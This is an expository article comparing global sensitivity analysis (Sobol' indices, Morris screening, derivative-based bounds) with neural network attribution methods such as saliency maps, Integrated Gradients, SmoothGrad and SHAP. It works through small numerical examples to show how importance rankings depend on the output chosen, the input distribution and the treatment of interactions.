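# Global sensitivity analysis and neural network attribution methods

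## What sensitivity analysis and attribution methods measure

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each input of a mathematical model contributes to the variation in the model's output. Hydrologists, nuclear engineers and economists apply it to computer simulations. They vary the uncertain inputs over stated ranges, run the simulation many times, and work out which inputs account for the spread in the results. Attribution methods, which come from machine learning, give each input or internal component of a neural network a score for its part in the network's output. A radiologist, for example, can use them to see which region of a scan led a classifier to report a tumour. Both kinds of method rank inputs by importance.

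Global sensitivity analysis and neural network attribution methods both address the question of which inputs matter to the output. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) includes this among the intuitive questions that lie outside any formal framework. It has no answer until an analyst specifies what the output is, which inputs the measure averages over, and what "matter" means.

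In *The future of sensitivity analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) urge modellers to specify the sensitivity of "what" to "what". The first "what" is the output. For a river model, it can be the error against measured flows, the peak flow, the runoff ratio or the full time series of flow, and a soil parameter that strongly affects one of these may barely affect another. For a classifier, it can be the score of one class on one image or the error rate over a whole test set.

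The input distribution is the probability distribution over inputs across which an importance measure averages. A small function shows why it belongs to the question. Let x_1 and x_2 each take the value +1 or −1, and let f(x_1, x_2) = 5x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2. There are four possible outputs:

| | x_2 = +1 | x_2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 = +1 | 12 | −2 |
| x_1 = −1 | −6 | −4 |

If x_1 is nearly always +1 in practice, the output jumps between 12 and −2 as x_2 changes, so x_2 clearly matters more. If both values of x_1 are equally common, x_1 ranks higher, as the calculation below shows. Some inputs have no natural distribution, such as a dimension that an engineer chooses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, describes the usual solution, which is to treat the design parameter as random, typically with a uniform distribution over the design space.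 The resulting ranking depends on this convention.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each sense in which an input can "matter" by stating what would make the input irrelevant. An input may matter because it is associated with the outcome, carries information that the other inputs lack, improves prediction, changes the value of a fitted function, or causes the outcome. Even in very simple cases, an input can matter in one sense but not in another. If two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when exactly one shows heads, neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but the two together determine it. If X determines M, and M determines Y, then intervening on X changes Y, so X matters causally, but X does not improve a prediction of Y that already uses M.

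### Local and global analysis

Local analysis describes a model around one point. The analyst starts from a reference input, changes one coordinate, and records the change in the output. For a smooth function and a very small step, the ratio of the two changes approximates the partial derivative. Global analysis lets all the inputs vary together over the input distribution. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, describe the inputs as fixed numbers in local analysis and random variables in global analysis.

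In the small function above, the local ranking of the inputs depends on the starting point. From (+1, −1), flipping x_1 changes the output by 2 and flipping x_2 changes it by 14. From (−1, +1), the changes are 18 and 2. The ranking reverses because the product term makes the effect of each input depend on the value of the other.

A derivative also doesn't account for how much an input varies. If a model adds four independent inputs with equal coefficients and standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all four derivatives are equal, but the inputs account for about 3, 13, 30 and 53 per cent of the output variance. Changing one input at a time also explores very little of the input space. When three inputs each range over an interval, the points reached this way enclose at most a sixth of the volume of possible inputs. With five inputs, the fraction is less than a hundredth.

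Local analysis is still useful for questions about a single case. If someone wants to know why a bank's model refused one particular applicant, an average over all applicants may not answer the question. The problem Razavi and colleagues describe arises when modellers use a local result to rank parameters for the model as a whole.

### Splitting the output variance

The most common global methods divide the variance of the output, its average squared distance from the mean, among the inputs. Variance is only a stand-in for uncertainty, and Scholbeck and colleagues report the common criticism that a single summary number discards too much of the output distribution. Other global methods compare whole distributions instead. Variance is convenient, though, because it can be divided exactly when the inputs are independent.

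The split rests on the functional ANOVA decomposition, also known as the Hoeffding or Sobol' decomposition (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance"). It writes a function of d inputs as a constant, plus one-input terms, plus two-input terms, and so on:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…d(x_1, …, x_d)

The constant f_0 is the mean output. The term f_i(x_i) is the mean output when input i has the value x_i, minus f_0. The term f_ij is the mean output when inputs i and j both have given values, minus f_0, f_i and f_j. It measures the interaction of the two inputs, which is the part of their joint effect that is not a sum of separate effects. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the term for a set of inputs is the average of the function over all inputs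 outside the set, minus the terms for every smaller set within it.

When the inputs are independent, every term except the constant averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every other term. The variances therefore add up:

Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…d

Here Y is the output and each V is the variance of one term. (If inputs depend on one another, covariances enter the sum and the split loses this simple form.) A function of ten inputs has 1,023 such terms, too many to read, so analysts usually report two numbers per input. The first-order index is the share of output variance that one input explains alone:

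S_i = V_i / Var(Y) = Var(E(Y | X_i)) / Var(Y)

In words: hold X_i at a value, average the output over everything else, and see how much that average varies as X_i varies. The total index is the share of variance that involves the input at all, alone or in interactions:

T_i = E(Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)) / Var(Y)

For the total index T_i, the analyst holds the other inputs fixed, measures how much the output varies as X_i alone changes, and averages that variance over the settings of the other inputs. With three inputs, T_1 is the sum of the variance shares of the four terms f_1, f_12, f_13 and f_123.

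If both inputs of the earlier small function are equally likely to be +1 or −1, the mean is 0, the one-input terms are 5x_1 and 3x_2, and the interaction is 4x_1x_2. Their variances are 25, 9 and 16, which add up to 50, the variance of the four outputs in the table. So S_1 = 25/50 = 0.50 and S_2 = 9/50 = 0.18, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.32. Both total indices include the interaction, which gives T_1 = 0.82 and T_2 = 0.50.

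Now leave the formula alone and let x_1 be +1 nine times in ten:

| | x_1 = +1 half the time | x_1 = +1 nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 50 | 53.2 |
| S_1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| S_2 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Interaction share | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| T_1 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| T_2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The ranking has reversed on both indices. The mean of x_1 is now 0.8, and around that mean the product 4x_1x_2 behaves mostly like 3.2x_2, which increases the one-input term for x_2 from 3x_2 to 6.2x_2. How much of a function counts as interaction therefore depends on both the function and the input distribution.

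A model is additive when it has no interaction terms, so that f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i). In an additive model, the first-order index S_i equals the total index T_i for every input, and the first-order indices sum to 1. An additive model can be nonlinear, as a sum of squares is. A product of two inputs is not additive because the inputs interact. In any model, S_i is at most T_i, and 1 − Σ S_i is the share of variance that comes from interactions. In the two-coin example, all the variance comes from the interaction, so each coin has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

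### Learning a value and fixing a value

When inputs interact, an analyst has to choose between the indices based on the purpose of the ranking. Sensitivity analysts distinguish two tasks in particular.

Factor prioritisation assumes that each uncertain input has a true value that further measurement could reveal, and that there is money to measure only one. The best input to measure is the one whose true value would, on average, reduce the output variance the most. Learning X_i leaves an expected variance of E(Var(Y | X_i)). By the law of total variance, the expected reduction is Var(E(Y | X_i)), which is S_i times the output variance, so the first-order index is the right one to rank by. This reduction is an average, and learning a particular value can increase the variance. In the small function with equally likely values, learning that x_2 is +1 leaves the outputs 12 and −6, whose variance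 is 81, compared with the original 50, while learning that x_2 is −1 leaves a variance of 1. The mean of the two variances is 41, a reduction of 18 per cent, as S_2 = 0.18 implies.

The other task, factor fixing, is to find inputs that the analyst can set to any constant in their range without affecting the output, usually to simplify the model. A first-order index of zero does not show that an input can be fixed. For example, a model's output might be a weighted sum of four indicators, where each indicator has mean zero and the weights are themselves uncertain. The output averages to zero whatever value a weight takes, so every weight has a first-order index of zero. But if the standard deviations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for both the indicators and the weights, and the mean weights are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the fourth weight has a total index of 0.58. The total index is safe to use because its numerator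 is an average of variances, none of which can be negative. If the average is zero, the output does not vary with the input at any setting of the others, apart from settings of probability zero. In practice, analysts fix inputs whose total index is close to zero and accept a small error.

The two tasks can require opposite rankings of the inputs. Let three independent inputs take the values ±1 with equal probability, and let f = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3. The output variance is 13. The first-order and total indices of x_1 are both 0.31, while x_2 and x_3 each have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.69. Someone who can measure only one input should measure x_1, since learning x_2 or x_3 alone does not reduce the output variance. Someone looking for the input whose removal changes the output least should also pick x_1.

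### Three families of attribution methods

Gradient methods start from the partial derivative of a chosen output, such as the score for "dog", with respect to each input. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, finds all of them in one pass, so these methods need little computation even for an image with a million pixels. A saliency map displays the size of the derivative at each pixel. A raw gradient is a local measure, with the limits described above. Integrated Gradients, a later method, uses a baseline, which is a reference input such as a grey image that stands for the absence of features. It averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, its scores depend on the function, the input and the baseline, but not on the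 distribution of the data. Sensitivity analysts also use gradients, but average squared derivatives over the input distribution.

Perturbation methods change or remove part of the input and measure the effect on the output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the score of a part as f(x) minus f(x without the part), where the part may be a patch of an image, a stretch of a time series or a column of a table. A network cannot run on a missing pixel, so these methods must replace whatever they remove, and the substitute can produce an input unlike any in the network's training data. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the rows of a whole data set and measures the rise in prediction error. Researchers also perturb a network's internal components by setting an activation to zero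 (zero ablation) or replacing it with the activation from another input (activation patching).

Shapley methods use a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the model's inputs as the players. They require a value for the model's output when only a given subset of the inputs is present, for every subset. An input's Shapley value is the average change in this value when that input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. SHAP values divide a single prediction among the inputs, and Shapley effects divide the output variance. On the small function, take (+1, +1) as the input and (−1, −1) as the baseline. The output rises from −4 to 12, a change of 16. Removing x_1 alone lowers the output by 18, and removing x_2 alone lowers it by 14. These perturbation scores add up to 32, twice the actual change, because each includes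 the whole interaction. The Shapley values are 10 and 6, which add up to the actual change of 16. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's value on all 2^d subsets of d inputs.

Fumagalli and colleagues show that many measures from both fields fit one scheme. The user first chooses whether to explain one prediction or the model in general, and whether the explanation covers single inputs, groups or interactions. The user then fills in the absent inputs with a baseline, a draw that ignores the values of the other inputs (marginal replacement), or a draw from the distribution given those values (conditional replacement). Finally, the user chooses how much of the interactions to count towards each input. The main single-input measures fit this scheme as follows.

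| Measure | What it divides or tracks | Filling in for absent inputs | Interactions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | output variance | random draw, independent inputs | none |
| Shapley effect | output variance | random draw | an equal share |
| Total index | output variance | random draw, independent inputs | in full |
| SHAP value | one prediction | baseline, marginal or conditional | an equal share |
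| Occlusion of one input | one prediction | baseline | in full |
| Permutation importance | prediction error | marginal | in full |

Gradient methods reflect these effects only in part, because the derivative of a term in the decomposition is a different quantity from the term itself.

### A short history

Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition in 1948, long before either field developed its current methods. Razavi and colleagues trace the idea of variance-based sensitivity back further, to Karl Pearson in 1905, and identify the Fourier analysis that Cukier and co-workers used in the 1970s as a precursor of the modern methods. Ilya Sobol' set out the variance-based framework in a 1990 Russian paper, which appeared in English in 1993. In 1991 Max Morris proposed a screening method that requires little computation and changes one input at a time from many starting points. Toshimitsu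 Homma and Andrea Saltelli added the total index in 1996.

Machine learning developed its attribution methods separately. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance with random forests in 2001. Saliency maps and occlusion followed in the early 2010s, as neural networks became the dominant approach to image recognition. Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953. Art Owen applied it to sensitivity analysis in 2014, to divide variance among inputs, but its use on predictions spread only after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented SHAP in 2017.

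### Attribution as a form of sensitivity analysis

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpretable machine learning, which seeks to understand trained models and how people build them, is sensitivity analysis applied to machine learning. They describe the process of building and explaining a model as a chain of functions. One turns data and training settings into a model, another turns training settings into an estimate of error, and a third turns a model, a data set and the settings of an explanation method into an explanation. In this account, every interpretation method measures how some output in the chain responds to some input. This description covers saliency maps, Shapley values and studies of which training settings affect accuracy.

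They support the claim with examples of rediscovery. Partial dependence, a popular way of plotting the average effect of an input, reworks the low-order terms of Hoeffding's decomposition. Ablation analysis of training settings closely resembles the one-at-a-time designs used in sensitivity analysis. Machine learning researchers began grouping inputs only recently, after sensitivity analysts had worked on it for decades.

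Their sharpest criticism is that in machine learning, the method often determines what the interpretation means, whereas sensitivity analysts name a task, such as factor prioritisation or factor fixing, and choose an index that suits it. There is no definition of ground-truth importance, and scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

The paper also addresses several objections. Some machine learning researchers may see little reason to care about a field as little known as sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues reply that earlier work deserves credit, that a common framework clarifies existing methods, and that some techniques from sensitivity analysis remain largely untried on learned models. They claim that the framework covers the common methods, but not every method. They concede that analyzing a model alone cannot show whether an input changes the real outcome as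 opposed to the predicted one, which requires further assumptions, such as a causal graph. They leave aside unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, but point to early work that explains clusters by similar means. They also acknowledge that sensitivity analysis often assumes independent inputs, which training data rarely provide.

The historical and mathematical parallels are convincing, and some of the vocabulary has since merged. The 2026 survey of simulation models lists SHAP and permutation importance among the ways to obtain global sensitivity measures. But a shared name doesn't help researchers choose a method. Razavi and colleagues, who work in sensitivity analysis, say that the field's methods rest on different philosophies and can give conflicting results for the same problem. They contrast this with optimisation, where an optimal solution stays optimal whichever algorithm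 finds it. The most useful practice machine learning could adopt from sensitivity analysis is to state the task before choosing a method.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues still call the absence of reference explanations an open problem in 2026, and cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for judging explanations. They note that "ground truth" can mean either the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data or the features that influence the trained model, including spurious ones. They adopt the second meaning and build artificial data from which they can remove a part cleanly, then treat the resulting drop in the model's output as that part's true importance. This makes a test possible, but the definition also fixes how interactions are counted. On the small function, with (−1, −1) standing for absence, the true scores at (+1, +1) would be 18 and 14. Correctly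 computed Shapley values of 10 and 6 would rank the inputs the same way but match neither score.

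## What gradients reveal about importance: theory

A nonlinear function has different slopes at different points, so the meaning of a gradient score depends on where the gradient is taken. Attribution methods take it at the input under study, at points around that input, or along a line from a baseline to it. Sensitivity analysts average it over the whole input distribution, and a theorem relates this average to the total index.

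### Four gradient attribution methods

Let f(x) be the output of interest for input x, such as a network's score for "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the saliency map for image classifiers, which scores each pixel by the absolute derivative of f with respect to that pixel. For a colour image, it takes the largest absolute derivative among the pixel's three colour channels. If f were linear, the size of a pixel's weight would be a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to x a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives. Small changes to the pixels with the largest derivatives therefore affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is a further assumption.

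Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input is set to zero. An input of zero therefore always scores zero. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* because saliency maps tend to look speckled. They followed one pixel's derivatives along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. The derivatives changed substantially, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. Averaging over about 50 copies, with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, gave the clearest maps, although Smilkov and colleagues had to judge clarity by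 eye. The noisy copies form a kind of input distribution, but not always a sensible one. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of them have pixel values outside the valid range, and puts the proportion as high as 12.6 per cent.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations between the baseline x′ and the input x approximate the method's integral.

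| Method | Score of input i | Where it takes the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | \|∂f(x)/∂x_i\| | at x |
| Gradient times input | x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i | at x |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + ε_k)/∂x_i, with Gaussian noise ε_k | in a cloud around x |
| Integrated Gradients | (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, for α from 0 to 1 | on the line from x′ to x |

Removing one input at a time also fits this scheme. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the resulting drop in output equals the input's value times its average derivative along a line on which only that input moves. The choice of line affects the score for the earlier function 5x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2, whose derivative with respect to x_1 is 5 + 4x_2. When x_1 moves from −1 to +1 while x_2 stays at +1, the derivative is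 always 9 and the score is 2 × 9 = 18. When both inputs move together from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1), x_2 averages zero, so the derivative averages 5 and Integrated Gradients gives 2 × 5 = 10, which here is also the Shapley value.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it stops responding to further increases in an input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, a unit that returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise:

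f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x can account for the rise. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the saliency score and gradient times input are both zero. SmoothGrad barely helps, because when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the range from 0 to 2, fewer than one noisy copy in a million lands below 1, where the slope is. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the line from the baseline to the input. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

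Gradient times input can also jump when the output barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a unit whose output stays at zero until x exceeds 10 and then rises with slope 1. As x passes 10, its score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10. With a baseline of 0, the Integrated Gradients score equals the output, which changes continuously.

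Integrated Gradients scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The sum therefore depends only on the two ends of the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Consider f = (x_1 − x_2)², with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Both derivatives are zero all along the line, so both variables score zero. This correctly describes the difference between the two points, since the output is zero at each. But if x_1 and x_2 vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a total index of 6/7, or about 0.86, so scores for one input and one baseline cannot replace a ranking over the input distribution.

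The axioms behind Integrated Gradients do not close this gap, since they also concern one input and one baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight-line path because, among methods that follow a single path, only this one always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Even so, reasonable methods can divide credit for interactions differently. For the function min(x_1, x_2), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x_1 because x_1 is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley values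 split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

### The Morris method and cancelling slopes

Max Morris's screening method replaces the single line with many starting points across the input range. The analyst rescales each input to run from 0 to 1 and divides the range into a grid of p levels. From a random grid point, the analyst raises one input by a fixed step Δ and computes its elementary effect:

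EE_i = [f(x with x_i + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

An elementary effect is the slope of the model's output over a large step in one input. Moving each of the d inputs once from a starting point takes d + 1 model runs, so R starting points take R(d + 1) runs. Morris originally summarized each input's elementary effects by their mean and standard deviation.

The mean elementary effect can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. For (x_1 − x_2)² again, on the four levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with a step of 2/3, the elementary effect of x_1 ranges from −4/3 to +4/3, because raising x_1 moves it closer to x_2 from some starting points and further away from others. Over all the starting points that the grid allows, the mean is exactly zero, while the mean absolute effect is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.82. In their survey *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014)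 credit Campolongo and colleagues with adding the mean absolute effect for this reason.

The standard deviation, or spread, of the elementary effects of x_i measures how much the slope varies with the starting point. If a function is additive and linear in x_i, every elementary effect of x_i is the same and the spread is zero. A large spread means that the input's effect is curved or that it interacts with other inputs, but the spread cannot distinguish these two causes.

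Signed gradients cancel in the same way when averaged. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball classifier. Brightening a white ball on a dark background raises the score, while brightening a dark ball on a light background lowers it, so the gradients at the ball's pixels may average to near zero over many such photographs. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs of everyday objects. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping.

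For an input x_i that is uniform on (0, 1), the signed average of the derivative equals the output at x_i = 1 minus the output at x_i = 0, averaged over the other inputs. This follows from integrating the derivative across the range. The function's behavior between the two ends doesn't affect the result, just as it doesn't affect the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores.

### Average squared derivatives and the total index

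Squaring the derivative before averaging prevents cancellation. The derivative-based measure is

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

where the average runs over the input distribution. It also deals with saturation in the one-ReLU example: if x is uniform on (0, 2), the squared slope is 1 half of the time, so ν is 0.5.

A short argument links ν_i to the total index T_i when inputs are independent. The terms of the functional ANOVA decomposition that contain x_i sum to a function u_i. The rest of f does not depend on x_i, so f and u_i have the same derivative with respect to x_i. The terms are uncorrelated and average to zero, so the mean of u_i² is the part of the variance that involves x_i, which is T_i · Var(Y). u_i also averages to zero over x_i for any fixed values of the other inputs.

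The remaining step uses the Poincaré inequality, which limits how far a function can stray from its mean if its slope is small. For any sufficiently smooth function u on (0, 1) with mean zero,

∫ u² dx ≤ (1/π²) ∫ (u′)² dx

Writing u as a sum of cosine waves, a_1 cos(πx) + a_2 cos(2πx) + …, shows where π² comes from. The wave a_k cos(kπx) contributes a_k²/2 to the integral on the left and (kπ)² times as much to the integral of the squared slope. This factor is smallest for k = 1, where it equals π². Applying the inequality to u_i at each setting of the other inputs and averaging over the settings gives, for inputs uniform on (0, 1),

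T_i ≤ ν_i / (π² Var(Y))

If f is linear in x_i, so that f = a·x_i + b where a and b may depend on the other inputs, then T_i = ν_i / (12 Var(Y)) exactly, because a uniform variable on (0, 1) has variance 1/12. In this case, the general bound is about 22 per cent too high. For an input whose effect is cos(kπx_i), the bound is k² times the true index.

A small ν_i therefore shows that an input is unimportant. If the bound on T_i is 0.02, fixing x_i affects at most 2 per cent of the variance. A large ν_i does not by itself show that the input is important, because it can come from either a strong effect or a weak effect with many steep oscillations.

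The bound can also take little computation. Estimating all the ν_i by finite differences takes N(d + 1) model runs for N sample points, the same number as for total indices, although Kucherenko and Iooss report that N can generally be smaller for the ν_i. Reverse-mode differentiation, of which backpropagation is an example, gives all d derivatives at a point for at most four to six times the computation of one run, however large d is.

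### Conditions on the screening rule

Screening with ν_i requires a function without jumps and an input range without gaps. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) considers an input that is uniform over two separate intervals, (0, 1) and (2, 3). A function that equals 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one has a derivative of zero at every possible input, yet the input completely determines the output. A jump in the function causes the same failure. The bound therefore applies to a ReLU network's score, which has kinks but no jumps, but not to the label the network assigns, which jumps at the decision boundary and has zero slope everywhere else.

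Estimating ν from a sample can miss an important input. Suppose a function of one uniform input rises from 0 to 1 within a band of width 0.001 and is flat elsewhere. The true ν is 1,000 and the total index is 1, but a hundred random points all miss the band about nine times in ten, and the estimated ν is then zero. Saturation is therefore still a problem, because an input can be ruled out on a near-zero estimate only if the sample is large enough to find the steep regions.

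The size of ν_i also depends on units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres divides ν_i by a million and leaves T_i unchanged. The constant in the bound compensates for this. It is (b − a)²/π² for an input uniform on (a, b), and the variance σ² for a normal input. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the inequality to a wide class of continuous distributions, each with its own constant. In an example from Roustant and colleagues, the output is the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, so each ν_i is 1 and the bound of 0.5 equals the total index exactly. Re-expressing each input as its percentile, which is uniform on (0, 1), makes each ν_i infinite but leaves the total indices at 0.5.

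Lamboni and colleagues also tested the ranking on a function of 20 inputs that Morris had devised, after giving the inputs several different distributions. Only the first ten inputs have an appreciable influence. Four of those ten, along with one of the inactive inputs, show the pattern:

| Input | Total index | ν_i | Upper bound on total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.192 | 2,250 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.173 | 2,044 | 0.209 |
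| 3 | 0.165 | 31,653 | 7.981 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 2,857 | 0.029 |
| 14 | 0.003 | 43 | 0.014 |

Input 2 has a larger ν_i than input 9, but its total index is less than a sixth of input 9's. The bound ranks these two inputs in the right order because it accounts for the narrow distribution of input 2, but it gives input 3 by far the largest value. It correctly screens out input 14. The derivatives took 210,000 model runs and the total indices 4.4 million, though Lamboni and colleagues chose these sample sizes for accuracy, not to compare how many runs each method needs.

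The bound and the total index rank the inputs in the same order when all the inputs enter the function in the same way. Kucherenko and Iooss work through the example of the g-function, a standard test case that is a product of V-shaped functions, one for each input. The bound is useless as an estimate of the total index, but it preserves the order because it is nearly five times the index for every input (3.83 against 0.788 for the most important and 1.18 against 0.242 for the next).

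For normal inputs, signed and squared averages together say more than either does alone. Let w_i be the mean signed derivative, and suppose that x_i is normal with mean zero and variance σ_i². Two results in the survey by Kucherenko and Iooss then combine into

σ_i² w_i² ≤ T_i · Var(Y) ≤ σ_i² ν_i

The difference between ν_i and w_i² is the variance of the derivative over the input distribution, the counterpart of Morris's spread. If the derivative hardly varies, the two limits nearly meet and a large ν_i does establish importance. The more it varies, the farther apart the limits are, and the true index could be anywhere between them.

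### A function that reverses the ranking

Let x_1 and x_2 be independent and uniform on (0, 1), and let

f = x_1 + 0.1 sin(10πx_2)

The first term rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second oscillates through five cycles with an amplitude of 0.1. The first term has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.0833, and the second has a variance of 0.005. The function is additive, so each input's first-order and total indices are equal.

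| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 1 | 2 |
| ν_i | 1 | 4.9 |
| Upper bound on total index | 1.15 | 5.66 |

The derivative with respect to x_2 is π cos(10πx_2), whose average square is π²/2, or about 4.9. Ranking by ν_i therefore puts x_2 well above x_1, although x_1 accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. The theorem still holds, but both bounds exceed 1, so they are uninformative. The mean absolute derivative also gives the wrong order, so squaring does not cause the error. Replacing the second term with a finer ripple, 0.01 sin(1000πx_2), worsens the mismatch, lowering the total index of x_2 to 0.0006 and raising ν_2 to about 493.

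The raw gradient with respect to x_2 is larger than the one with respect to x_1 at 79 per cent of inputs. SmoothGrad corrects this ranking because its cloud of sampled points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, covers enough of the ripple for the positive and negative slopes to nearly cancel. The average derivative with respect to x_2 is then at most 0.023, compared with 1 for x_1.

The Morris method also ranks x_1 first here, because its steps are large. On the four-level grid, every elementary effect is 1 for x_1 and 0.13 for x_2. Since the effects of x_2 have zero spread, the ripple looks like a gentle straight line. On a six-level grid, every grid point falls where the sine is zero, so x_2 appears to have no effect. The method cannot properly capture variation on a scale much smaller than its step, which Kucherenko and Iooss count among its main drawbacks. Derivatives capture this variation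 but give it more weight than its share of the variance warrants.

### Active subspaces and tighter bounds

The active subspace method looks for important directions in the input space, which may combine several inputs. Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, describe the procedure. The analyst computes the gradient at many points, multiplies each gradient vector by its own transpose, and averages the resulting matrices:

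C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

Each eigenvalue of C is the average squared slope of f along the direction of its eigenvector. If only the first few eigenvalues are large, a function of those directions can approximate f. For (x_1 − x_2)², the gradient always lies along the direction (1, −1). One eigenvalue is 4/3 and the other is zero, so this single direction describes the function exactly.

An input's activity score is the sum of the leading eigenvalues of C, each multiplied by the square of the input's weight in the corresponding eigenvector. With all d directions included, the score equals ν_i, the i-th diagonal entry of C, so the method has the same weakness as ν_i. For the sine function, C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4.9, so the leading direction is x_2. An analyst who kept only that direction would discard x_1, which accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. Yue and Ökten propose global activity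 scores, which replace the derivatives with differences between randomly drawn points.

Duan and Ökten build a Shapley value from the same matrix in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (2023). An input's score is ν_i plus half the sum of the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in its row. They describe these entries as second-order interactions, but the off-diagonal entry is 1 for f = x_1 + x_2, which has no interaction. For the sine function the entry is zero, and the scores are again 1 and 4.9.

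Another line of work tightens the bound by weighting the squared derivative before averaging it. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, study measures of the form E[w(x_i)(∂f/∂x_i)²]. For a uniform input on (0, 1), the classical weight is x(1 − x)/2, which gives the bound

T_i ≤ E[½ x_i(1 − x_i)(∂f/∂x_i)²] / Var(Y)

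The weight is largest in the middle of the range, where a slope lies between the most pairs of low and high values, and falls to zero at the ends. The bound is exact for an input with a linear effect. Heredia and colleagues generalise this with a formula that takes any suitable increasing or decreasing function and gives the weight that makes the bound exact for it. An analyst can estimate the one-input term of the decomposition from data, then build the weight to match it. Weights also extend the method to some heavy-tailed distributions, for which no unweighted Poincaré inequality holds. In a flood model, the weighted bounds were clearly closer to the total indices than the unweighted ones.

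Better weights do not fix the problem in the sine example. The classical weight lowers the bound for x_1 from 1.15 to the true value of 0.94, but it lowers the bound for x_2 only from 5.66 to 4.64. This is because a weight that depends only on position applies equally to gradients from a ripple and gradients from a trend.

Lower bounds are more useful than upper bounds for establishing importance. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) estimates total indices from derivatives by expanding the model in a set of basis functions. Because the squared terms of the expansion add up to the index, a truncated sum gives a lower bound. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the weighted upper bounds to independent groups of inputs, allowing dependence within each group.

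### What a local gradient answers correctly

The raw gradient is still a correct measure of a different quantity, the effect that a very small change in each input would have on this particular output. In the saturated example, no small change to x = 2 alters the output, so the gradient is correctly zero.

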